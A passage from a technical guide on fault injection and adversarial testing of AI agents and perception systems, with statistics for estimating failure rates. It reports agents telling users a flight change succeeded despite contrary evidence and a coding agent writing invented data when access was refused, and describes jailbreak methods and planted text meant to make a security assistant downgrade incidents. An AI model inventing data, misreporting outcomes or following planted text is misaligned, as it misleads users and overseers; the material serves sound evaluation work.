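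Faults also differ in persistence. A permanent fault recurs on every call until somebody repairs it, a transient one soon clears by itself, and an intermittent one comes and goes. Persistence determines whether retrying helps. If each call fails independently with probability 0.2, all three attempts will fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the fault is permanent, retrying won't help, so the agent should find another source or tell the user.

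Some faults cause failures without an explicit error to warn the agent. When Zhou and colleagues injected faults into messages between cooperating agents, 20.7% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign that something was wrong. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing.

A short delay in one step can also cause a much longer delay overall. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together. The whole job took 48 seconds longer on average, with a median increase of 14 seconds. A few very slow runs must account for much of that average. Run times also vary without an added delay, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

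### A fault mix taken from real bug reports

Testers must also decide how often each fault should occur, and an invented mix can make an agent look more robust or more fragile than it is. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on reported problems. They collected discussions from 1,774 public software repositories for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A language model labelled 57,240 discussion threads by fault type and persistence, and 13,824 described a fault that the team could reproduce.

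MCP-Injector sits between the agent and its tools. It passes on each call and can alter, delay or withhold the response. It picks faults in the same proportions as they appear in the bug reports, so 91.3% of the faults it picks are permanent, including the 65.6% that are permanent explicit errors.

The team gave 25 tasks to two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B. Each model ran in three agent frameworks (the software that plans steps and passes results to the model), with three random seeds. Every combination ran under three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs:

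- The agent called its tools directly.
- MCP-Injector was in place but passed everything through unchanged.
- MCP-Injector was in place and injected faults.

The pass-through condition controls for the effects of the extra software between the agent and its tools, which could itself slow calls down or garble responses. A tester who compared only the first and third conditions would blame the injected faults for that damage. The pass-through added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call. Its scores differed from those with direct calls by at most 0.55 points out of 10, in no consistent direction, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The team could therefore attribute the much larger drop in the third condition to the faults.

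| Measure | Pass-through | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Average task score, out of 10 | 8.08 | 3.23 |
| Runs completed, 20B model | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Runs completed, 120B model | 96.9% | 91.1% |

The score fell by 60%, but most agents still finished and gave an answer. Even among runs that finished under both conditions, the score fell from 8.26 to 3.53. A company that monitored only whether its agents finished would have noticed little of this drop.

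The larger model was no more fault-tolerant than the smaller one. With unfinished runs counted as zero, each kept roughly two-fifths of its fault-free score. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between these shares runs from 39 percentage points in favour of the smaller model to 37 in favour of the larger, so either could still have a substantial advantage. Both models also come from one family, so the result is weak evidence about scale in general. The choice of framework may matter more than model size, although Iannillo and colleagues consider their evidence for this only suggestive.

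### What the fall from 8.08 to 3.23 measures

A permanent fault in this experiment started with the agent's first tool call and affected every later call to any tool. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector delivered were transient or intermittent, and in most runs the agent never had a working tool. The experiment therefore mainly shows what agents do when all their tools are broken, a harsher condition than "realistic faults" suggests.

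Bug reports also overstate how common permanent faults are. People report a tool that never works, but few report a timeout that disappears on the second try. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix of faults a stress profile, which reflects how often people reported each kind of fault rather than how often it occurs in service.

The scoring can also give the lower mark to the agent whose behaviour a company might well prefer. When its map search failed, one agent told the user that the tool was unavailable and offered to try another way, and the language model grading the runs gave it zero. Another agent did unit conversions from memory instead of calling the tool it was supposed to use, and scored 9.3 for task completion. A fault-injection test should therefore define the right response to each fault beforehand, including when the agent should stop, and score that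 response separately from task completion.

### Faults that clear on a retry

ReliabilityBench tested milder faults. Gupta ran 20 tasks, such as booking a flight or processing a return, with faults on roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls. Most were timeouts, rate limits and partial responses that a retry could fix. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old by now. The success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct, a simple agent design, and by 10 for Reflexion, a design in which the agent also reviews its own mistakes.

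The difference between these small drops and the 60% fall in the MCP-Injector study probably has more to do with how long the failures lasted than with which agents were tested. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found little harm when each tool call had a one-in-five chance of failing. The studies used different tasks, models and scores, so the exact effect of duration is unknown. But a claim that an agent "tolerates tool failures" means little without the duration of those failures.

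Gupta also concludes that rate limits do the most damage, because agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with rate limits alone and 96.25% of runs with a mixture of faults. With 80 runs of each kind, the difference is only two successes (75 against 77), far too small to support the conclusion.

### Did the agent ignore the evidence?

An agent that acts on a tool's false result has ignored evidence that the result was false only if that evidence reached it before it acted. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how often testers could wrongly report that an agent ignored such evidence.

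In the main example, a user asks an airline agent to change a flight. The test blocks the change, but the booking tool still returns "success". If the agent then looks up the reservation, it will see the old flight. Suppose the false success arrives at step 4. In one run, the agent tells the user at step 5 that the flight has changed, and looks up the reservation at step 6. In another, it looks up the reservation at step 5, sees the old flight, and at step 6 still tells the user that the flight has changed.

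Both agents make the same false statement, so a test that checks only the outcome will score them equally. But the first agent trusted a tool that had reported success, while the second ignored evidence it had already seen. The first arguably should have checked before telling the user, and an automatic lookup after each change would give it the evidence in time. That lookup wouldn't correct the second agent's fault, because it already had the evidence.

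He and colleagues ran this kind of fault on five models and analysed 141 runs. Agents relied on the false result in 101 of them. The contrary evidence appeared in time in only 17 of those 101 runs, too late in 27, and never in the other 57.

To learn how often agents disregard evidence, one also needs the runs in which they saw it in time and acted correctly. The shares reported for each model imply these counts:

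| When the contrary evidence appeared | Runs | Agent relied on the false result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the result | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After it had used the result | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

Agents relied on the false result in 72% of all runs, but in only 30% of the runs where they had seen the evidence in time. The evidence may not explain the whole difference, since an agent that looks things up first may also be more careful in other ways. The models differed greatly in how often they looked things up first. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the true reservation before using the result in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false result once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs and relied on the false result every time.

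The design of the test can also change the result. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none. Agents relied on the false result in all 115 runs, up from 76.

Another injected fault gives clearer evidence of agents overlooking a contradiction. It moved a booking's return date earlier, so that the date conflicted with the outbound flight in the same response. Agents always had this evidence in time, but they relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

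An agent may correct itself without repairing the damage. In 26 of the 27 flight-change runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer stood by its false claim at the end, but by then a real customer might have left for the airport. He and colleagues therefore recommend measuring separately whether the agent avoided the error, whether it later corrected itself, and whether anyone undid the consequences.

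### When the action worked but the reply was lost

The opposite fault occurs when a tool carries out an action but the agent never receives the confirmation. The agent may then try again and pay a bill twice. Assuming success is also risky, because the confirmation may be missing because the action failed.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested agent software using recorded model responses and a simulated system that logged every action it carried out. Xu compared three simple versions of the software with a full version that gave each action a fixed identifier, so that the target system could recognise a repeated request. After crashes and replayed requests, each simple version repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials. When the reply was lost or delayed, each did so in 66 of 100. The full version repeated no actions in either set of trials.

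The 66% depends on which actions were tested, so it is not an estimate of how often agents repeat actions in real use. Every trial that added an alert or updated a ticket produced a repeat, but no trial that changed a case's status did, because the target checked the current status and rejected the second request. The rate would have been lower if the test had included more status changes.

Software can avoid repeating an action without knowing whether the action took place. When Xu switched off the step in which the full version checks the target system after a crash, the software still produced no repeats. But in all 100 trials where a crash followed a completed action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. These protections also slowed the software, and the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The results come from one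 author's software and 24 constructed cases, so other systems may behave differently. Any tester can copy the method of counting actions in the target system's own records, which is useful because the agent's account may be wrong after a crash.

### The same error, delivered differently

An agent's response to a fault also depends on where the error message appears in its conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied 13 open models. In the first experiment, six of them received a temporary error that a retry would fix. When the error stayed in the tool's response, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the software removed the failed call and described the error in a note added to the user's message, the same five almost always retried.

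That change could also do harm. When Llama-3.3-70B met an error it couldn't fix, such as denied access, it correctly stopped in 95% of cases if the error stayed in the tool's response, but in only 2% if the software replaced the failed call with a note that included advice to stop. When the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

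Woo and colleagues built the last arrangement into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on the Loud/Quiet benchmark. They also tested a coding agent on tasks where a data service refused access. The agent wrote a results file with invented data in 5 of 12 runs without the note, but with the note it reported the problem in all 12 and never wrote a file. Twelve runs are too few to estimate a rate, but inventing data is serious enough that testers should check for it whenever they cut off an agent's data source.

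A test report should therefore give the exact error text and where it appeared, because another framework may deliver the same fault differently. Advice to retry is harmless for a lookup, but if a payment's confirmation went missing, it can cause the repeated actions that Xu counted.

### Fog, darkness and lost sensors

For a perception system, such as the cameras and software that let a car detect other vehicles, the most common faults are poor conditions. Developers state the conditions that the system should handle, called its operational design domain. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes how to check the limits of this domain by creating scenarios that approach and then exceed them, and measuring how performance declines. As in hardware stress tests, testers must exceed the limits to find the margin.

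In practice, testers usually take labelled images and apply an artificial change at increasing strength. For blur, they widen the filter that smears each pixel into its neighbours. For lighting, they scale the brightness up or down. For fog, they fade distant objects more than near ones. One recent study lets through a fraction

$$e^{-0.06\,s\,d}$$

of the light from an object $d$ metres away, where $s$ is the fog's intensity from 0 to 1. At 50 metres, 22% of the light gets through at half intensity and 5% at full intensity.

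Sensor loss has no such scale, so the tester works through a list of cases. A car with six cameras has six ways to lose one and 15 ways to lose two. Persistence also matters, since a camera can be dead from the start, drop a single frame or cut out repeatedly. A frozen camera needs a separate test because it keeps sending a valid image of a scene that has changed, like a tool that returns an out-of-date record.

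### How the limits differ between models

The fog formula comes from Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. They tested three vehicle detectors on 7,481 road images under 4,201 combinations of fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. They scored each detector by

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of vehicles found, $FP$ the number of false detections and $FN$ the number of vehicles missed. The required score was 0.65. A detector that finds 65 of 100 vehicles and reports 35 that aren't there just meets it.

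| Detector | Score in clear conditions | Score in half-intensity fog and the lowest light | Combinations where it met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

In fog and darkness, the detector with the best clear-weather score was the only one to fail, so choosing a detector by its benchmark score on clear images would have been a mistake for those conditions. But this reversal is unusual. YOLO11s met the requirement in 769 combinations where Faster R-CNN didn't, and the opposite happened in only 28. RT-DETR-L did badly overall partly because it started only 0.049 above the requirement, so a lower requirement would have changed the results.

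Li and colleagues measure the margin in two ways. The performance margin is the score minus the requirement, and the distance to the boundary is the smallest change in the weather that would bring the score down to the requirement. With fog, darkness and rain all at one-third intensity, they predicted a score of 0.6865 for YOLO11s, which is a performance margin of 0.0365. The nearest boundary was 0.16 away on intensity scales from 0 to 1. A detector with a small performance margin may still be far from the boundary if its score declines slowly as the weather worsens.

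Testing every combination of three conditions at nine levels takes 729 evaluations. The team located the boundary with about 69 by choosing each test based on earlier results. This method can miss small regions of failure. In 2 of 190 trials, it missed one of the six or thirteen failing combinations. All the weather was artificial, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the boundaries hold for real weather on new roads.

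Combined conditions deserve particular attention because a system that handles each one separately may fail when they occur together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a severe breakdown in a simulated scene with full cloud, extreme rain, substantial fog, a low sun and a tree blocking part of the view.

### An average can hide large changes

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested a driving model that plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and explains its decision in words. They chose noise, fog and lighting over gradient attacks because these occur in ordinary driving and safety standards require developers to consider them. Across 1,996 scenes, the average distance between the planned path and the path the car took rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres under the heaviest noise. Yet in 70.6% of scenes, the planned path differed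 from the one the model planned from clear images by more than 5 metres on the study's measure.

The 5-metre shift is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure Priyadershi and Frtunikj define combines the differences at all 64 points of the path. A total of 5 metres corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 metres per point (5/√64), although they call it enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed. Some of the change may also be ordinary variation, because the model chooses its output partly at random. Even noise typical of a working camera produced shifts of this size in 18.8% of scenes. Rerunning the model on the clear images with different random seeds would show how much the path varies by chance, serving the same purpose as MCP-Injector's pass-through condition.

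The study still shows why testers should report more than an average. If some paths get better and others get worse, the average error may barely move while many individual plans change. The study didn't let the model drive on after a bad plan, so it can't show how many of these changes would have led to a crash. It also degraded all the cameras together, so it didn't test the loss of just one camera.

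### Why a weather margin differs from an attack margin

Testers can measure how much an image must change before a perception system fails, either by adding increasing amounts of fog or by searching for the most damaging pixel changes. Fog is only one of many ways to change an image by a given amount, so the worst change of that size is at least as harmful and usually far more so. A detector that works in thick fog may therefore still fail after a change that nobody can see.

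Resistance to pixel attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to fog, as the fog tests by Croce and colleagues showed. Testers of pixel attacks usually allow changes of only a few levels out of 255, while thick fog can turn distant parts of an image almost uniformly grey. In theory, a system that withstood every change as large as the one fog makes would also withstand fog.

The two margins also answer different questions. A weather margin tells a developer when the car should slow down or hand over to a driver, while an attack margin indicates what somebody could do on purpose. (Adaptive stress testing falls between the two, because it searches for failures but favours probable ones.)

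An attacker can also wait for bad weather. A sticker that fails to hide a stop sign from a detector at noon may succeed at dusk in the rain, when the detector is already closer to failing. Once testers have found the system's operating limits, they should therefore repeat their attacks near those limits as well as in clear conditions.

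## Count failures and estimate how often they will occur

After attacking a system and injecting faults, a tester has counts of attempts and failures. People use these counts to make three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the system can fail, that an attacker with a given budget can make it fail, and that it will fail a certain number of times a year.

### Possible, achievable and frequent failures

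A tester needs only one reproducible run to show that planted text can make the security assistant downgrade a serious incident, provided that clean runs rule out ordinary error. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this kind of result an existence proof in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and their objections to success rates don't apply to it.

To show that an outsider can cause the downgrade within 100 attempts, the tester has to give the attack the outsider's access, allow 100 attempts, and repeat the whole campaign from scratch several times. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. If 6 of 10 campaigns succeed, the estimated success rate at that budget is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 88%.

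Predicting the number of downgrades in a year also requires facts about the world outside the test:

$$\text{expected failures}=\text{uses}\times\text{share attacked}\times\text{success rate per attack}$$

If an attack succeeds 40% of the time and intruders plant the text in 50 alerts a year, the company should expect about 20 downgrades. If a popular hacking tool starts adding the text automatically and 5,000 alerts contain it, the company should expect 2,000. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be the probability of harm in deployment.

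Test prompts may also differ from the inputs the system will receive. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Without some reason to think that the test prompts resemble real inputs, even a perfect score gives no upper bound on the failure rate in use.

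### What zero failures rules out

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out a rate that high, which would mean about 1,000 failures a day in a system used a million times a day.

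Kaur calculates how many trials without a failure it takes to rule out a given failure rate, and how likely a smaller test is to miss failures at that rate. The last column of the table uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out at 95% | Chance that 520 trials show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
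| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure, but this is true only in a narrow sense. Kaur's example compares two possible failure rates for a model, 1% and 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One failure in those 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would normally produce about five failures. Both results are therefore encouraging, and a clean run still can't cancel a failure that somebody has already reproduced.

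### Repeated attempts that aren't independent

An attack with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt looks harmless, but over 1,000 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

The calculation changes if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the average failure rate is 0.1% because one scenario in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. An attacker limited to one scenario still has only a 0.1% chance of success after 1,000 attempts. Real results usually fall between this case and independence. In the Gray Swan attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, for example, attackers given a hundred attempts succeeded less often than they would have if the attempts were independent. An attacker who learns from each attempt can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

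Dependence also weakens a clean result. Testers often write a few templates and produce many variants of each, and a system that withstands one variant will probably withstand the others. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates with 25 variants each. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 880 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. If all variants of a template always gave the same result, there would be only 120 independent trials and the limit would be 2.5%. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation. A test without failures can't reveal the correlation, however, so the tester has to estimate it from a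 similar test in which some trials failed.

The failure rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counted 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts but sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%. Users receive individual responses, so they would want to know the rate per response.

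### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose an agent fails 19 of 40 attacked tasks before a repair and 11 of the same 40 afterwards. The failure rate has fallen from 47.5% to 27.5%, or by 20 percentage points. A simple 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.20\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.475\times0.525}{40}+\frac{0.275\times0.725}{40}}\approx0.20\pm0.21$$

This runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of 41, so the repair may have achieved nothing.

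But the formula treats the two sets of tasks as unrelated. Some tasks are hard for both versions, and comparing each task with itself removes that source of variation. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that failed only before the repair and $c$ the number that failed only afterwards. The standard error of the difference becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The same totals of 19 and 11 are compatible with very different results:

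| Failed only before | Failed only afterwards | Failed both times | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 11 | 8 to 32 points |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 4 to 36 points |
| 19 | 11 | 0 | −6 to 46 points |

In the top row, the repair fixed eight tasks and broke none. In the bottom row, it fixed 19 and broke 11, which looks more like chance. Both rows show a net gain of eight tasks, so readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the totals. Testers should therefore publish the result for each task. These intervals are rough with so few tasks, and an exact test is safer. In the top row, if the repair had made no difference, all eight changes would be in the same direction only 0.8% of the time.

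Detecting a small difference between low failure rates requires a much larger test. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

### Why published success rates often can't be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that compared two ways of making the chatbot Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the request and succeeded on 31% of requests. The paper's own method, which varies the settings that control the model's randomness, succeeded on 89%. But GCG got one response per request, while the paper's own method tried 49 settings with eight responses each and kept the most promising of the 392. If a model complies 1% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of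 392 independent responses will comply. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. An extreme example shows how this can happen. If a model complies 40% of the time with half the requests and never with the others, the average is 20%, and at most half the requests can succeed. If it complies 20% of the time with every request, the average is the same, but nearly all the requests will succeed within 49 attempts.

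In another test, 83% of unaltered requests to Llama 2 succeeded at least once when each was sent 50 times at a high temperature. A large published comparison had reported a success rate of 88% for its best attack on this model, with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it works better than repeating the unaltered request.

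*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the attempt budget and stopping rule determine whether a score measures success per attempt, success within a budget or the time to the first success. If a report gives only an attack success rate of 60%, readers can't tell which of these was measured.

The choice of requests can also distort the attack success rate, because a model that answers acceptable requests can get a high rate without doing anything wrong. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly cause a model to breach OpenAI's policy if it complied.

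### When the judge makes mistakes

Testers often have a language model decide whether each response is harmful. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail 50% of the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Equal accuracy doesn't prevent the bias, because the judge's mix of errors differs between the two systems. If the tester knows $t$ and $f$ for each system, they can correct the measured rate by subtracting $f$ and dividing by $t-f$.

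False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. The measured rate is then about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten flagged responses are harmless. A test of 3,000 responses would produce about 33 flags, few enough for a person to check them all.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses from attacked models that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%). Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these responses, were on average only slightly better than guessing.

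The selection left out every response that the original judge had considered safe, including plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so the study doesn't show that judges do no better than chance on attacked responses in general. It does show that judges often can't tell real successes from another judge's false alarms, which is a serious problem for attacks that stop at the first flagged response. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

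Adding more judges may not help, because judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. For agents, a program that checks what happened, as in AgentDojo, avoids most of this uncertainty.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses can still affect many users, but counting such failures directly requires sampling many responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once for 74% of the requests.

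To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity in a direction associated with compliance, sampled responses from that version, and weighted each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $\pi(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to response $y_i$, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe model are harmful, and each is a thousand times less likely under the original model. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, a tester who sampled 500 responses from the original model would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

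The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using a tenth to a twentieth as many. But a rate that is accurate for one wording may be wrong for another. For one request, the most harmful of 25 paraphrases raised the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Ten thousand direct samples are too few to check an estimate as low as 1 in 8 million. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, and any errors by the judge carry over into the estimate.

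Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* when they estimated how often a model wrote insecure code. In one task, the unsafe version produced none of the insecure programs in their reference sample, and importance sampling underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 60.

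Their alternative starts with a model before and after safety training. They reverse the change from training and exaggerate the reversal until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and use the sampled failures to estimate how fast the rate changes with each step, then extrapolate back to the trained model on a logarithmic scale. In one example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at a setting 5.5 steps from the trained model. If each step back divided the rate by 5, the trained model would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000. If each step divided it by 6, the model would fail about 0.6 times in 100,000, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate.

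Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, including some for failures rarer than 1 in 10,000. The worst was about eight times too low. All the tests used short pieces of code and versions of one small model, so nobody yet knows how well the method works for agents or long conversations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe model. It samples only from the original model and devotes more compute to partial responses that seem to be heading for failure.

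### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

The methods described so far estimate how often a model fails on given prompts. In use, a model will also receive queries that nobody tested, and some may be much more dangerous. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how dangerous the worst of these will be.

One forecasting method estimates the probability $p$ that the model shows the unwanted behaviour on each test query. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, relating $-\log(-\log p)$ to the logarithm of the number of queries. On this line, $-\log p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, from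 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. They report that 72% were this accurate across a wider range of test sizes, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

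They also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ queries causes a failure when the model answers each once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This can be high even if every $p_i$ is small. With 1,000 queries at 0.1% each, it is the same 63% as before.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with freely sampled responses also gave good forecasts. Importance sampling could reduce the compute needed for such estimates.

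The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. They are therefore much better suited to ordinary chatbot use, where past queries are a reasonable guide to future ones, than to attacks by a determined adversary. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

### Can attacks show whether a system meets a safety standard?

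Safety standards for machinery set limits on failure rates that are far too low for a tester to verify by counting failures directly. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, convert the strictest level for a system in continuous operation to between 10<sup>−13</sup> and 10<sup>−12</sup> failures per second. The higher rate is one failure in about 32,000 years. They propose using attacks to avoid the enormous tests needed to verify such a rate. They reason that an attack finds the worst case, so the failure rate under attack should be an upper bound on the rate under dust, lens flare and other ordinary disturbances.

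They trained classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with many different defences, and attacked 100 images in each test. They calculated

$$\text{failure rate}=\frac{\text{misclassified images}}{\text{total computing time in seconds}}$$

The worst rates were roughly 0.1 per second for digits and 100 per second for photographs. Meyers and colleagues concluded that every configuration fell far short of the standards.

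The inference is flawed partly because the formula divides by computing time, while a safety standard concerns time in operation. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 attacked images wrong. If it processes them in one second, its failure rate is 10 per second, but on a computer ten times as fast, the rate is 100 per second. A car's camera supplies images at the same pace either way, so the faster computer makes the car no more dangerous. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that faster hardware raises the failure rate they calculate, and they found that the defences lowered it mainly by slowing the classifier down.

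The measured rate is not an upper bound either. A better attack might find more failures, as they admit, and heavy rain may change an image far more than the attacks did. Some of their attacks on the digit classifiers never succeeded, so this reasoning would suggest a failure rate of zero. Yet even if a perfect attack failed on 100 independent images, the upper limit on the share of vulnerable images would still be 3%. The test could therefore never show that a system meets the standard.

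Attacks can't show that a system misses the standard either, unless someone knows how often comparable conditions occur in use. The conclusion about these classifiers is probably right for a simpler reason: as Meyers and colleagues also mention, ordinary test errors are already far too frequent. The accuracy they give for photographs is 99.83%, which at one image per second means an error about every ten minutes. Even this comparison counts every misclassified image as a dangerous failure, although a car may correct the error in the next frame.

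A sounder estimate for accidental faults would take the rate of each fault from maintenance logs and multiply it by the share of those faults that lead to a dangerous error. Suppose a camera fault occurs once every 1,000 hours and every resulting error is dangerous. To stay below 10<sup>−12</sup> failures per second, the system must mishandle fewer than about 4 in a million such faults. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 830,000 independent trials without a failure for this one kind of fault.

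*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a later doctoral thesis by the lead author, repeats the conclusion that such systems miss safety standards by a wide margin, but still doesn't link the attack results to operating conditions. It also describes a newer measure that predicts when a model will fail under attack, so that developers can reject weak designs early. This use of attack results is more defensible, because choosing between designs doesn't require knowing how many failures will occur per hour on the road.

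## Judge a test that found no failures

Suppose a tester plants hostile text in 3,000 alerts and the security assistant never downgrades an incident. The statistical upper limit on the failure rate, about 0.1%, covers only attacks like the ones the tester tried. The assistant may be strong, or the attacks may have been so weak that almost any system would have passed. More trials of the same kind can't settle which, but four questions help:

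- Does the attack succeed more often when the attacker gets more attempts or more freedom?
- Does it succeed against an undefended copy of the system?
- Did the tester revise it against this particular defence?
- Did a person check the scores, including those of the attempts marked as unsuccessful?

Researchers learned to ask these questions after many defences looked strong until somebody attacked them properly.

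### Defences that hid the gradient

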